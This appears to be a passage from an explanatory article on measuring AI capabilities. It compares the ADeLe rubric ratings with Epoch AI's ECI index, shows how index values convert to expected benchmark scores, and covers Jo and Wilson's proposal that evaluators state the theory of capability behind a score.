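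Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to test with those that their questions cover over a suitable range of levels. SciBench, a set of college science problems, did best, with two of five abilities both claimed and measured. Nine of the 14 had no such overlap. A high score on such a benchmark may still be useful, but the benchmark's label poorly describes what the model can do.

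The rubrics work least well for the strongest models. Even at level 5, the best of the 15 models had success rates well above zero, so they failed too rarely for their 50% points to be located directly. Zhou and colleagues made every curve pass close to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the weight in the fit. Abilities above 5 therefore depend partly on the choice of level 20. Models have improved greatly since then, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that the scales need a new version.

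The team nevertheless considers them a better basis for evaluation than indices fitted to a pool. It argues that a statistical analysis can't find an ability that all the models in a pool share, or one they all lack, because such an ability explains none of the differences between them. Earlier analyses of language models had found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and benchmarks. The team objects that the ECI has the same weakness, that its scale changes with the models and benchmarks, and that one number can't explain why a model fails at a particular task.

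Epoch AI agrees that its values can change, but refitting has seldom changed the order of the models much. The ECI also covers far more models, including recent ones, and needs only published scores, while the rubrics require access to every question and answer. The team's objection is much stronger for someone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job, because a profile of 18 abilities is more informative for that purpose than one average.

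### From an index back to tasks

An index fitted to a pool can also be translated into statements about tasks. Epoch AI does this by plotting each benchmark's scores against the models' ECI values and fitting an S-shaped curve through the points. The curve gives the expected score on that benchmark for a given ECI value. The table uses the difficulties and slopes that Epoch AI has published for two benchmarks.

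| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Converting to expected benchmark scores removes the arbitrary zero and unit, because the expected scores are the same whichever zero and unit Epoch AI chooses. It also shows how much room each benchmark has left. Going from 150 to 170 on Epoch AI's scale adds 29 points to the expected score on WeirdML but very little on ARC-AGI, where the expected score is already near its maximum.

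To be criterion-referenced, "72% on ARC-AGI" must still be restated as "solves about 72% of a set of abstract visual puzzles", preferably with an example puzzle. Even then, the figure is an estimate for a typical model with that ECI, and a specialized model may do much better or worse. An actual score is better evidence, so the conversion is most useful for benchmarks that haven't been run on the model.

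Epoch AI uses a similar translation for single fields. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Readers can see from these scores where the model is relatively strong, but they still need the curves to learn which problems it can solve.

### Saying what a higher score means

Measuring ability in bits, rewards or rubric levels depends on an idea of what ability is. Ability means finding rules in C-test ONE, earning rewards in Legg and Hutter's definition, and meeting a set of demands in the rubrics. Jo and Wilson call such an idea a theory of capability and argue that evaluators should state theirs.

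To show how much the choice of theory can matter, researchers gave seven small open models eight kinds of task, phrasing each question in several ways, and analyzed the results under four theories. Average accuracy and ability estimates from item response theory (IRT) ranked the models in much the same order, though IRT separated some models that accuracy could not. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a lower IRT ability estimate on the task with the easier questions.

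The other two theories describe a model by the skills it has mastered. In the simpler one, each task requires certain skills. Recommending movies requires social reasoning, so bad recommendations lower a model's social reasoning score. The other theory adds world knowledge to the skills that movie recommendations require. Most of the bad recommendations are then attributed to a lack of world knowledge, and the models' social reasoning scores come out much higher. Both analyses used the same answers, so those answers can't show which list of skills is right.

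Theories made for people can also be wrong about AI because they usually treat mistakes as random errors that cancel out over many questions. A model's mistakes often depend on wording or formatting, and benchmark writers usually phrase each question only once, in a consistent style. If that style suits one model, adding more questions of the same kind won't remove the advantage.

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a short card with every result. It would state what a higher score is supposed to mean, whether the tasks require separate skills, and which conditions the evaluators varied or kept fixed. It would also report whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. For a plain average, the stated meaning of a higher score could be as modest as "it gets more of these questions right".

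Jo and Wilson also consider two objections. Some researchers regard benchmarks as engineering tools that should be simple and fast, and care only that better scores tend to go with better products. Others judge a benchmark by whether it predicts failures, accidents or user satisfaction, whatever ability it measures. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but point out that people often use the same scores to make claims about general ability, safety or progress.

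Both objections are convincing as long as the score is used for something close to its original purpose. An engineer doesn't need a theory of intelligence to compare two averages and see whether last night's change broke anything, but someone who cites the same averages to show that a model has become more intelligent needs to say what "intelligent" means and why the benchmark's questions measure it.
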